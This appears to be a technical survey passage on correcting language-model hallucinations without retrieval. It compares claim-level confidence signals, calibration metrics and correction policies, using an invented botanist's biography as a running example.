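# Correcting Language Model Hallucinations from the Model's Own Confidence, Without Retrieval

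## Hallucination, confidence and the idea of self-correction

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state false claims as fact. Researchers call such a claim a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for a co-author's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

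The usual remedy for hallucination is retrieval, in which software fetches documents or search results and gives them to the model as evidence. A smaller body of work tries to correct hallucinations without retrieval. A model's behaviour often contains signs that a claim is doubtful, such as conflicting dates for the same event. These methods use such signs to find doubtful claims, then revise them using information already stored in the model. This is called intrinsic self-correction, or more plainly, correction from memory. The signs are called internal confidence signals, meaning any estimates of a claim's truth based on the model's probabilities, its own statements, its repeated answers or its internal activations.

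The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) defines hallucination so as to exclude text that any part of the training data supports, so a popular myth that the model repeats would not count. This excludes a hard case for correction from memory, because a model that learned the myth will also tend to endorse it when asked again. Falsehood is the better test here, but it requires something to check claims against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) judges every claim against a stated reference, such as a database or a document, and marks claims that the reference cannot settle as "unknown".

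The unit of analysis is the claim because a single answer can contain both supported and unsupported information. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained both. They split the text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. This section calls them "claims" because an "atomic fact" may be false.

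The person, biography and confidence scores in this example are all invented. The biography contains five claims: "Elsa Morvik was a Norwegian botanist from Bergen. She studied in Copenhagen and wrote a flora of the Lofoten Islands, which came out in 1921." (A flora is a catalogue of a region's plants.)

| Claim | Model's confidence | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Morvik was a Norwegian botanist. | 0.95 | True |
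| 2. Morvik came from Bergen. | 0.90 | True |
| 3. Morvik studied in Copenhagen. | 0.85 | False: it was Uppsala |
| 4. Morvik wrote a flora of the Lofoten Islands. | 0.60 | True |
| 5. The flora came out in 1921. | 0.30 | False: it was 1912 |

### Missing knowledge and failed recall

Claim 5 could be wrong for either of two reasons. The right year, 1912, may never have been stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Or the weights may hold 1912, and the model would produce it in answer to a direct question, but wrote 1921 in the middle of a biography. Correction from memory can repair failed recall, but it can repair missing knowledge only where the answer follows from other things the model knows.

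In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to measure how often models fail to store a fact and how often they store it but fail to recall it. To test storage, they showed a model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it continue the text or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" A model counted as knowing the fact only if most of its replies to each of the four questions were right.

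GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then among the strongest models, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet they failed the recall test on roughly a quarter to a third of them when answering directly, and on 11–12% when they could write out intermediate reasoning first. Across the models built for such reasoning, writing it out recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not directly recall, compared with 5–20% of those it had not stored. Some of the unstored facts may have been recovered because they follow from other facts, or because the storage test missed a few that were in fact stored.

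This is the best evidence that correction from memory has something to work on, though it probably overstates how much. Wikipedia facts are fairly prominent, and the four-question test is strict. A model fails if it gets Oasis right in only one direction, even though a biography may need just that direction. The outlook is worse for arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model just after its first stage of training should hallucinate on at least the share of such facts that appeared only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

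The two causes also respond differently to intervention inside the model. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested steering, which shifts a model's activations in a chosen direction while it writes, on three small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering removed up to 22% of hallucinations where earlier tests had shown that the model had the relevant knowledge, and under 8% where they had not. So the distinction is real, but even most errors of failed recall remained.

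*Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes an intermediate case between knowing and not knowing, in which a model has no clear preference for the right answer. It describes correction without outside knowledge as possible but unlikely in this case. Declining to answer may then be better.

### The loop

Most methods of correction from memory are variations on one procedure.

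1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Score each claim with an internal confidence signal.
3. Revise the claims that score below some threshold.
4. Score the revised claims, and keep a revision only if it does better than the original.

With a threshold of 0.5, only claim 5 is selected for revision. Suppose the model changes the year to 1912 and the new claim scores 0.70. The revision is kept because its score is higher than the original 0.30. If the model had proposed 1919 and scored it at 0.25, the original claim would have been kept or sent back for another revision.

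Methods differ mainly in how they revise the answer. *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents ConFix, which gives the model its own confident claims as reference material. Chain-of-Verification has the model answer separate questions about its draft. Some methods don't use a numerical score, and some flag doubtful claims without revising them.

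The correction loop uses no outside information. Its acceptance test only compares the model's confidence scores with each other, and claim 3, which is false but has a confidence of 0.85, is never considered for revision. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, objects that the value of a revision depends on what information the second pass has that the first lacked, and that repeated samples from one model provide no independent evidence. In defence of the method, the recall experiments suggest that a second pass can retrieve from the model's memory something the first pass missed, though how often it does so is an empirical question.

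"Without retrieval" means using no documents, search engines or databases during correction, but a method may still use a second model. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, call their detector "zero-resource" because it uses no external database, yet they had ChatGPT compare GPT-3's sentences with further samples from GPT-3. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4 to split answers into claims.

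Splitting text into claims requires little knowledge of the subject, so using a stronger model for that step does little harm to the idea of self-correction. Using a stronger model to judge the claims can do more harm, because its own knowledge can affect the verdict. In one comparison by Manakul and colleagues, with four samples per passage, their score's correlation with human ratings of whole passages was 0.76 when ChatGPT did the checking and 0.73 when GPT-3 checked itself. Researchers may also use search to evaluate the results, since the restriction on retrieval applies only to the correction method.

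### Does confidence track truth?

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy: of all the claims a model holds at 80%, about 80% should be true. The standard summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the claims into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\bigr|$$

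Here $n_k$ is the number of claims in group $k$ and $N$ the total. Say a model makes 100 claims. It holds 80 of them at 0.90, and 60 of those (75%) are true. It holds the other 20 at 0.40, and 10 of those (50%) are true. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.8 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.14.$$

The model is overconfident in the large group and underconfident in the small one. Without the absolute value, these two errors would partly cancel, and the gap between average confidence (0.80) and overall accuracy (0.70) would be only 0.10.

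A low ECE does not make a signal useful for correction. If 70 of those 100 claims are true, a model that assigns 0.70 to every claim has an ECE of zero, but its scores can't show which 30 to revise. The correction loop depends on a good ranking, which is measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Morvik biography has three true claims and two false ones, which make six true-false pairs. The true claim has the higher confidence in every pair except one, where false claim 3 outranks true claim 4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

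Some papers instead report the area under the precision-recall curve, often as AUPRC or AUC-PR. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of all false claims that the detector flagged. The curve plots one against the other as the threshold changes. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) points out that AUROC keeps the same meaning whatever the mix of true and false claims. The baseline for the precision-recall area changes with that mix, because random flagging achieves a precision equal to the share of false claims.

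The area under the precision-recall curve can make a detector look far better or worse than it is, because the score expected from random guessing equals the share of items the detector is looking for. In the SelfCheckGPT test, 73% of the sentences contained errors. The best detector scored 93.4 out of 100 at finding them, but random guessing would have scored 73.0. The same detector scored 67.1 at finding the accurate sentences, which looks mediocre but is well above the chance level of 27.0. When errors are rare, even a detector that does well on other measures can score low. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, simulates a classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision, a close relative of the precision-recall area, of 0.32. For a model whose claims are 92% true, the chance level for finding the false ones is 0.08.

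### Scoring the answer

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that a reference source supports. The biography scores 3/5, or 60%. Min and colleagues built the FActScore measure on this idea. It gives all claims equal weight and leaves out any prompt the model declined to answer. The researchers warn that a model can raise its score by saying less.

Hence recall up to $K$ claims. If $S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ the number one would want from a full answer, then

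$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K},$$

where $P$ is factual precision. *FactReasoner* (2025), a method for assessing long answers, gives an example with a precision of 0.43 and an F1@K of 0.57 at $K = 7$: many claims were wrong, but the answer contained nearly as many supported ones as the measure asks for. The choice of $K$ matters a great deal. *FactAlign* (2024), on training models for factual long answers, uses $K = 100$ as its main setting, and at that setting a flawless biography of five claims would score below 0.10.

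### Correcting, deleting, softening, declining

A system can handle claim 5 in several ways, which affect the measures differently. At $K = 5$, the original biography's precision and F1@5 are both 0.60.

*Correcting* the year to 1912 makes four of the five claims true and raises both precision and F1@5 to 0.80. *Deleting* the claim leaves three of four true, which raises precision to 0.75 and F1@5 only to 0.67, though the reader has learned nothing new. Deleting everything except claim 1 gives perfect precision but an F1@5 of 0.33.

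*Softening* replaces the claim with a weaker one, such as "the flora came out in the early twentieth century", which is true and still informative. A hedge such as "probably in 1921" keeps the wrong year but asserts it less firmly. Liu and colleagues insist that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are separate claims, and they treat the hedged form as testable only when it comes with a number. A grader that strips out "probably" will mark the hedged answer as a plain error.

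*Declining*, or abstaining, withholds the whole answer. The resulting error rate depends on the denominator. If a model answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 6 wrong, its error rate is 30% of the answers it gave but 6% of the questions it received. Huang's review recommends reporting both rates, together with coverage, the share of questions answered. Kalai and colleagues observe that most ordinary benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which rewards guessing over declining.

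In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared these options, except correction, on the same drafts. GPT-5.4 answered 2,280 prompts and produced 11,705 claims. The scorer checked claims against evidence supplied with each prompt, so the experiment does not test the model's memory, but it shows how each policy changes the figures. The last column is the product of the two before it.

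| Policy | Claims left | Precision | Supported claims left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 11,705 | 92.30% | about 10,800 |
| Decline whole answers | 7,365 | 98.25% | about 7,240 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.77% | about 10,690 |
| Soften, or delete if that fails | 11,085 | 98.65% | about 10,940 |

Deletion raised precision by more than six points solely by removing 882 claims, of which about 770 were unsupported and about 110 were supported. Softening restored roughly 260 claims in a vaguer form, with almost no loss of precision. Declining whole answers reached a similar precision but discarded a third of the supported material.

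A rise in precision after self-correction is therefore weak evidence that the model corrected any claims. To show correction, a study has to count the claims that changed from false to true and those that changed from true to false, then compare the result with that of simply deleting the claims with low confidence scores.

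## How confidence is assigned to each claim

A language model usually does the first step, splitting the answer into claims, and it has to make each claim understandable on its own. In the Morvik biography, "She studied in Copenhagen" should become "Elsa Morvik studied in Copenhagen", and "which came out in 1921" should become "Elsa Morvik's flora of the Lofoten Islands came out in 1921". If the pronouns are left in, a checker that sees only the claim cannot identify "she" and may match the date to another book.

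Splitting text only into sentences can hide errors within them. "Elsa Morvik was a Norwegian botanist from Bergen who studied in Copenhagen" is mostly true, but a single score for the sentence cannot show that Copenhagen is the error. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared claim-level and sentence-level scoring on biographies and on science and geography texts from five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Between 65% and 79% of claims were correct, compared with 35% to 58% of sentences. For every model, the best claim scores also separated right from wrong better than the best sentence scores did.

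Splitting text into very small claims also causes problems, mainly for checks that turn a claim into a question. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model that answers "comedian" when asked for Ryan's profession has not contradicted the claim. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but reveals the expected answer.

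Claims can also depend on each other. If Morvik never wrote a flora, no date for it can be right, yet scoring the claims separately may give the date a higher score than the book's existence. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long scientific answers, reports that extracting claims was expensive and often unreliable, and that dependence between claims made their scores hard to combine. Some claims never reach the scoring step. The splitter that Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) built for *FactSelfCheck* found nothing to check in 1% of sentences in one dataset and 6% in another. *FactSelfCheck* gave those sentences a default score of 0.5.

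### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. The cheapest confidence signal reuses the probabilities of the tokens that make up the claim. For a stretch of $J$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_J$, the two usual summaries are

$$\text{Avg} = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\log p_j, \qquad \text{Max} = \max_j\,(-\log p_j),$$

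and higher values mean more doubt. Take "The flora came out in 1921", with each word as one token. Suppose the model gave "1921" a probability of 0.2 and the other five words 0.95 each. The average is 0.31, equivalent to a probability of 0.73 per word, which looks fairly safe. The maximum is 1.61, and it comes entirely from the year.

Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, measured how much information is lost when token probabilities are reduced to summary statistics. They trained classifiers to detect hallucinated responses from the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B gave to each token. The best classifier that used the probabilities in order scored 0.67 on F1, which balances precision and recall, compared with 0.43 for the best one that used only summary statistics.

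This signal needs no extra text from the model, but a system must trace each rewritten claim back to the tokens it came from. The system also needs the model's probabilities, which some providers withhold, and another model's probabilities are a poor substitute. Manakul and colleagues used the average above to look for errors in GPT-3's sentences. GPT-3's own probabilities gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 83.2 out of 100, while LLaMA-30B's gave 75.4, barely above the chance level of 73.0.

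A model that is sure of the year may still divide its probability between "came out in" and "appeared in", which lowers the score because of wording rather than doubt about the fact. For some models, token probability barely correlates with accuracy. When Bouchard and colleagues compared the average token probability of whole biographies with their accuracy, the correlation was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but 0.03 for both Gemini 2.5 models.

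### P(True)

One way to avoid the wording problem is to allow the model only two possible replies. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and its own proposed answer, then asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)". To score a claim, a system can put the claim in place of the answer. This takes one short query per claim and requires access to the model's probabilities. If the provider hides them, the system can repeat the query and estimate P(True) from how often the model replies "(A)".

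The largest model in these tests had 52 billion parameters. On tasks ranging from trivia to programming, its answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than its answers overall. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, most scores were close to 0.5. Adding twenty examples mainly improved calibration and did less to help rank right answers above wrong ones.

The model's judgements also improved when it first saw several of its own answers to the question. In one prompt, it saw five answers to who the third president of the United States was (Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson again and Washington) before it judged "James Monroe". This helped on all the short-answer tasks, but less on tasks with long answers. Claims from a biography fall between the two, since each claim is short but the text around it is long.

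The weakness of P(True) is that the same model writes the draft and checks it. Whatever made "Copenhagen" likely in the draft can also lead the model to rate it as true in the check. Kadavath and colleagues note that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible, and that a model usually cannot distinguish its own text from someone else's.

### Verbalised confidence

A system can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Just Ask for Calibration* with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other models trained on human feedback, which can distort a model's underlying probabilities. They found that the stated numbers were usually better calibrated than those probabilities. The system can ask for the confidence together with the answer or afterwards, but if the claim comes from a finished draft, it can only ask afterwards. A typical prompt,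 from *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), repeats the question and the answer and adds, "Provide the probability that your guess is correct."

Asking for the confidence in a later request works with any chatbot and takes one query per claim. However, in the ChatGPT tests, this confidence was less well calibrated than confidence given with the answer. On trivia questions, the expected calibration error was 0.131 when the number came afterwards and 0.068 when it came with the answer. The error fell to 0.047 when ChatGPT produced two guesses first and then rated both. For claim 5, that would mean asking for two candidate years and a probability for each.

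A model's stated confidence also changes with the wording of the prompt. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models to rate the same answers again, using reworded prompts with the same meaning. Scores shifted by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. At that rate, rewording the prompt would change whether a system revises one or two claims in a text of 25.

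### Sampling consistency

Generating an answer several times gives evidence that does not depend on the model's rating of itself. If the model has learned when Morvik's flora came out, the same year should appear each time it writes the biography; otherwise, the year should vary.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues built on this idea, draws 20 further samples for the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original with each sample. In the best version, a language model decides whether the sample supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average:

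$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n.$$

Here $x_i^n$ is the verdict on sentence $i$ from sample $n$. A version that needs less compute replaces the language model with a small classifier for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails or contradicts another.

The test used 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote about subjects from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. At finding sentences with errors, the best version scored 93.4 and the version that needs less computation scored 92.5, while judging each sentence by GPT-3's least likely token scored 87.5. Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The best version's score for finding errors rose only to 93.6, but its score for finding accurate sentences rose from 67.1 to 73.1. So the reference text helped most in recognizing true sentences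 that the samples had failed to support.

Each sample takes as much computation to generate as the original answer, and comparing the samples adds to that. But the gains from more samples shrink quickly, and Bouchard and colleagues saw almost none beyond five. More samples cannot reveal an error that the model repeats every time. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, three further samples unanimously supported four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

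### FactSelfCheck: scoring triples

SelfCheckGPT scores whole sentences, so the Lofoten flora and its date get the same score when they appear in one sentence. FactSelfCheck applies the same idea to individual claims, writing each as a triple of head, relation and tail, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure).

A language model first lists the people, places and things in the answer, then the relations between them. It uses both lists to extract triples from the answer sentence by sentence, with the whole answer as context so that it can resolve pronouns. It then extracts triples from each sample using the same lists, so the same fact is more likely to take the same form in the answer and the samples.

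The simplest score is one minus the share of samples that contain the triple. If $n_f$ of the $N$ samples contain the triple $f$, its score is

$$H(f) = 1 - \frac{n_f}{N}.$$

Each claim is a triple that is checked against samples, and a high score means that the claim is probably false. There are three versions of the check. The first requires an exact match between the claim and one of the sample's triples. In the second, a model reads the text of each sample and decides whether it supports the claim, and the score is the share of "no" verdicts. The third works like the second but shows the model the sample's triples instead of its text.

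Here is the Morvik biography with five invented samples. The triple format splits claim 1 in two.

| Triple | The five samples | Frequency score | Text score | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Morvik, nationality, Norwegian) | All agree | 0.0 | 0.0 | True |
| (Morvik, occupation, botanist) | All agree | 0.0 | 0.0 | True |
| (Morvik, came from, Bergen) | Four agree, one names no town | 0.2 | 0.2 | True |
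| (Morvik, studied in, Copenhagen) | Four agree, one has Uppsala | 0.2 | 0.2 | False |
| (Morvik, wrote, Lofoten flora) | Two agree, two have "a catalogue of Lofoten's plants", one mentions no book | 0.6 | 0.2 | True |
| (Lofoten flora, came out in, 1921) | One agrees, three have other years, one has none | 0.8 | 0.8 | False |

With a cut-off of 0.3, both versions miss Copenhagen. The text version flags only the date. The frequency version also flags the flora, which is real, because the extractor recorded the "catalogue" as a different thing.

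Bergen and Copenhagen get the same score, although one sample doesn't mention Bergen while another contradicts Copenhagen. Counting omissions against a claim seems to help. Bouchard and colleagues compared a score that treats omissions as lack of support with one that ignores them and weighs only support against contradiction. The first score ranked claims better for all five models on both datasets. Apparently, a detail that the model includes only some of the time is more likely to be wrong.

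Sawczyn and colleagues tested the method on the same GPT-3 passages, with Llama 3.1 70B as extractor and judge. GPT-4o labelled the 5,488 resulting triples by comparing them with Wikipedia. The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve for finding false triples.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| FactSelfCheck, text version | 93.41 |
| FactSelfCheck, model compares triples | 92.25 |
| FactSelfCheck, frequency version | 87.99 |
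| SelfCheckGPT, sentence scores passed down to triples | 86.18 |
| Random scores | 65.79 |

The random score is high because two-thirds of the triples were false. SelfCheckGPT was also at a disadvantage because it cannot distinguish between triples that appear only in the same sentence. The share of triples flagged is more useful for judging whether the method could guide corrections. At the cut-off that worked best on this same data, the text version flagged 95% of the false triples and 47% of the true ones. SelfCheckGPT flagged 95% and 68%, respectively. The finer scoring therefore mainly reduced false alarms, and many true claims could still be revised needlessly. Even so, a list of flagged triples helped GPT-4o correct the passages more than a list of flagged sentences did.

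The finer split did not help find inaccurate sentences in these passages. FactSelfCheck's best sentence-level score was 92.45, against 93.60 for SelfCheckGPT with the same Llama model. The second dataset, FavaMultiSamples, contains 460 answers to varied questions from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and only 22% of its sentences have errors. The frequency version scored highest on this dataset at 48.52, compared with 46.91 for SelfCheckGPT and about 21 for random scores. That version was the weakest of the three on the GPT-3 passages, so it isn't clear from these two datasets which one to use. It was also poor at recognising accurate sentences in FavaMultiSamples, scoring 80.2 against a chance level of 78.3, while SelfCheckGPT reached 88.4.

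The versions differ widely in how many language model calls they need. A typical GPT-3 passage had eight sentences and 23 triples. With 20 samples already written, checking such a passage takes about 30 calls with the frequency version, 160 with SelfCheckGPT and 470 with the text version.

### Rephrasing the question or asking another model

A model may give the same wrong answer every time a prompt is repeated, but answer correctly when the question is reworded. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked a model, "Is 3691 a prime number?" It kept answering no and offered false factors such as 7 and 13. When they asked whether the only factors of 3691 were itself and one, it correctly said yes.

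SAC3 has a model write several versions of the question and discards any that change the meaning. It puts them to the original model, and puts both the original question and the new versions to a second model. Each of the three checks yields the share of replies that disagree with the original answer:

$$Z = Z_{\text{rephrased}} + \lambda\,(Z_{\text{second model}} + Z_{\text{both}}).$$

The weight $\lambda$, normally 1, sets how much the second model counts. On two sets of open questions, SAC3 reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.77, 14 and 7 points above plain repetition. It scored 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of yes-or-no questions, but in the set about prime numbers the true answer was always yes and the planted hallucination always no, so a detector could have scored perfectly by flagging every "no".

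Only the rephrasing part of SAC3 relies on the original model's knowledge alone. SAC3 also consults a second model, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence if both learned the same mistake.

TACO, a method for models that answer questions about images, keeps the verdict with one model. Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*, break an answer into yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a truck?" and put several paraphrases of each to the same model. They paraphrase because repeated sampling produces too little variety when the only replies are yes and no. One confidence score is the share of replies $\hat a_i$ that match the majority reply $\bar a$. The other weights each matching reply by the probability $\hat p_i$ that the model gave it:

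$$C_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\{\hat a_i = \bar a\}, \qquad C_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\{\hat a_i = \bar a\}\,\hat p_i.$$

If four of five replies are "yes", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, then $C_1$ is 0.8 and $C_2$ is 0.6. On the hardest part of a test about which objects an image contains, the small model LLaVA-1.5 was right 79.6% of the time when asked directly, 83.5% with $C_1$ and 84.9% with $C_2$. The stronger CogVLM2 gained less than a percentage point on the hardest part and lost more than a point on the easiest. Paraphrasing seems to help most when a model is sensitive to wording.

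For claims in long texts, re-asking has done worse than these results suggest. Bouchard and colleagues turned each claim into a question, collected several answers and measured their agreement, which gave AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.65. Many claims, like the one about Katherine Ryan, made bad questions. A publication year suits this check much better because it has one right answer.

### Which estimators do best

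For claims in long answers, the best recent evidence favours sampling consistency. Bouchard and colleagues scored each claim by the average probability that a sampled answer entails it, as estimated by a small inference classifier. Across the five models, this gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.79 on biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on science and geography. It was the best method, or within 0.01 of the best, in every case. The only other method that came close pools the claims from all the samples into a network and scores each claim by its position there, which takes far more work for almost the same result. Verbalised confidence did worse than both. The study did not test P(True) or token probabilities for single claims.

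*OpenHalDet*, a benchmark by Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), does include them, but it scores whole responses and uses smaller models. It compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets. These are the AUROCs for question answering, averaged over eight of the datasets:

| Estimator | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (average) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
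| P(True) | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT (inference classifier) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Best method that reads activations | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Among the estimators that use only the model's output, token probabilities did best on the Llama models and P(True) on the Qwen models. Methods that read the model's internal activations did better still, though the last row shows the best of eight for each model. Verbalised confidence ranked last or nearly last throughout.

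Meyer and colleagues found the opposite on 100 trivia questions. Verbalised confidence reached AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 for their two models, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement among three samples. The gap is large, but the figures are uncertain because each model made only eight or nine errors. On 100 claims from biographies, however, stated confidence differed only modestly between supported and contradicted claims. Perhaps a model can rate a short answer to a direct question better than a detail from its own prose. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that combining several samples beat a single stated confidence in most of its settings, which suggests a compromise.

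For a long answer, five samples and an inference classifier are the best-supported choice. P(True) needs less computation and is an option where probabilities are available. Neither method is precise enough to be trusted on individual claims. When Bouchard and colleagues discarded the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%, which implies that roughly 54% of the discarded claims were true.

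## Whether claim-level confidence matches accuracy

A system that revises every claim scoring below 0.5 relies on those scores being calibrated. Calibration research has mostly given each whole answer one confidence score and compared it with one grade, which is too coarse for an answer that mixes true and false claims.

### F-ECE

Yuan and colleagues proposed a framework for long answers in which each claim has three scores. Correctness records whether search results or reference answers support the claim. Relevance measures how far the claim bears on the prompt. Confidence comes from the model under test, through verbalised confidence, P(True) or sampling consistency. The framework multiplies correctness by relevance, then averages both sides over the $M_i$ claims in answer $i$:

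$$\text{corr}_i = \frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{j=1}^{M_i} \text{corr}_{ij}\times\text{rel}_{ij}, \qquad \text{conf}_i = \frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{j=1}^{M_i}\text{conf}_{ij}.$$

The last step sorts the $N$ answers into groups of similar average confidence and computes the usual weighted gap, called fact-level ECE or F-ECE:

$$\text{F-ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{corr}^{k}_{\text{avg}} - \text{conf}^{k}_{\text{avg}}\bigr|.$$

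Here $B_k$ is the set of answers in group $k$, and the two terms inside the bars are averages over that group. If all five claims in the Morvik biography are fully relevant, its average correctness is 0.60 and its average confidence is 0.72. The biography then goes in the same group as other answers with an average confidence near 0.72.

F-ECE compares answers rather than individual claims. It averages confidence and correctness over the claims in each answer before grouping the answers, so an overconfident claim can cancel an underconfident one. Suppose that every answer contains ten claims. The model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to five of them, of which three are true, and 0.5 to the other five, of which four are true. Average confidence and average correctness are both 0.70, so F-ECE is zero. Ordinary ECE over the individual claims is 0.30, and a system that revised the low-confidence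 claims would revise the more accurate half.

Weighting correctness by relevance causes a different problem, because it can make a calibrated model look overconfident. If the prompt was "What did Elsa Morvik publish?", a grader might give the claim that she came from Bergen a relevance of 0.1. The claim is true and the model's confidence in it is 0.90, but its weighted correctness is only 0.1, so the model counts as badly overconfident under F-ECE. Across a dataset, a model that has 0.80 confidence in every claim and is right 80% of the time has an F-ECE of 0.08 if its true claims have an average relevance of 0.9. Penalising irrelevant claims discourages padding, which is useful when grading an answer, but it makes less sense when deciding what to correct, because a true claim needs no correction even if it is irrelevant.

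A more recent definition, in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), avoids both problems by comparing confidence with accuracy claim by claim.

### The three observations

Yuan and colleagues applied F-ECE to five older models: GPT-3.5 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The prompts came from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several valid answers, and LongFact, which asks for detailed answers on a topic. The table gives the models' average confidence and the variance of calibration error across models, first at claim level and then at answer level. The last column gives the number of models whose F-ECE was higher than their answer-level ECE. There are no P(True) scores for GPT-3.5.

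| Signal and dataset | Average confidence (claim / answer) | Variance of error (claim / answer) | Models with higher claim-level error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised, ASQA | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.0040 / 0.0043 | 1 of 5 |
| Verbalised, LongFact | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.0025 / 0.0006 | 4 of 5 |
| P(True), ASQA | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.0018 / 0.0000 | 1 of 4 |
| P(True), LongFact | 0.70 / 0.81 | 0.0167 / 0.0003 | 2 of 4 |
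| Sampling, ASQA | 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.0080 / 0.0069 | 0 of 5 |
| Sampling, LongFact | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.0047 / 0.0014 | 2 of 5 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that claim-level calibration is a stricter standard because its error varies nearly ten times as much from model to model. The variance is at least three times as high on LongFact, but on ASQA the two levels barely differ, and claim-level error varies slightly less for verbalised confidence. The printed variance of 0.0000 for P(True) must be a mistake, since the four models' errors range from 0.28 to 0.38. Recalculating from those errors gives about 0.003 at both levels.

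A measure can vary more between models without being stricter. A stricter measure should produce higher errors, but F-ECE was higher than answer-level ECE in only 10 of the 28 comparisons.

The second observation is that a model's confidence in a whole answer follows its highest claim score, which would explain why models are overconfident about long answers. In plots of the scores, answer-level confidence was high and narrowly spread, much like the highest claim score in each answer. The averages for verbalised confidence fit this account, since the model was more confident in the answer than in its average claim in nine of ten cases. With sampling consistency on ASQA, however, all five models were less confident in the whole answer than in its average claim, so their answer-level confidence cannot have been following the highest claim score. The whole-answer scores were probably lower because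 two samples can disagree as whole answers while sharing most of their claims.

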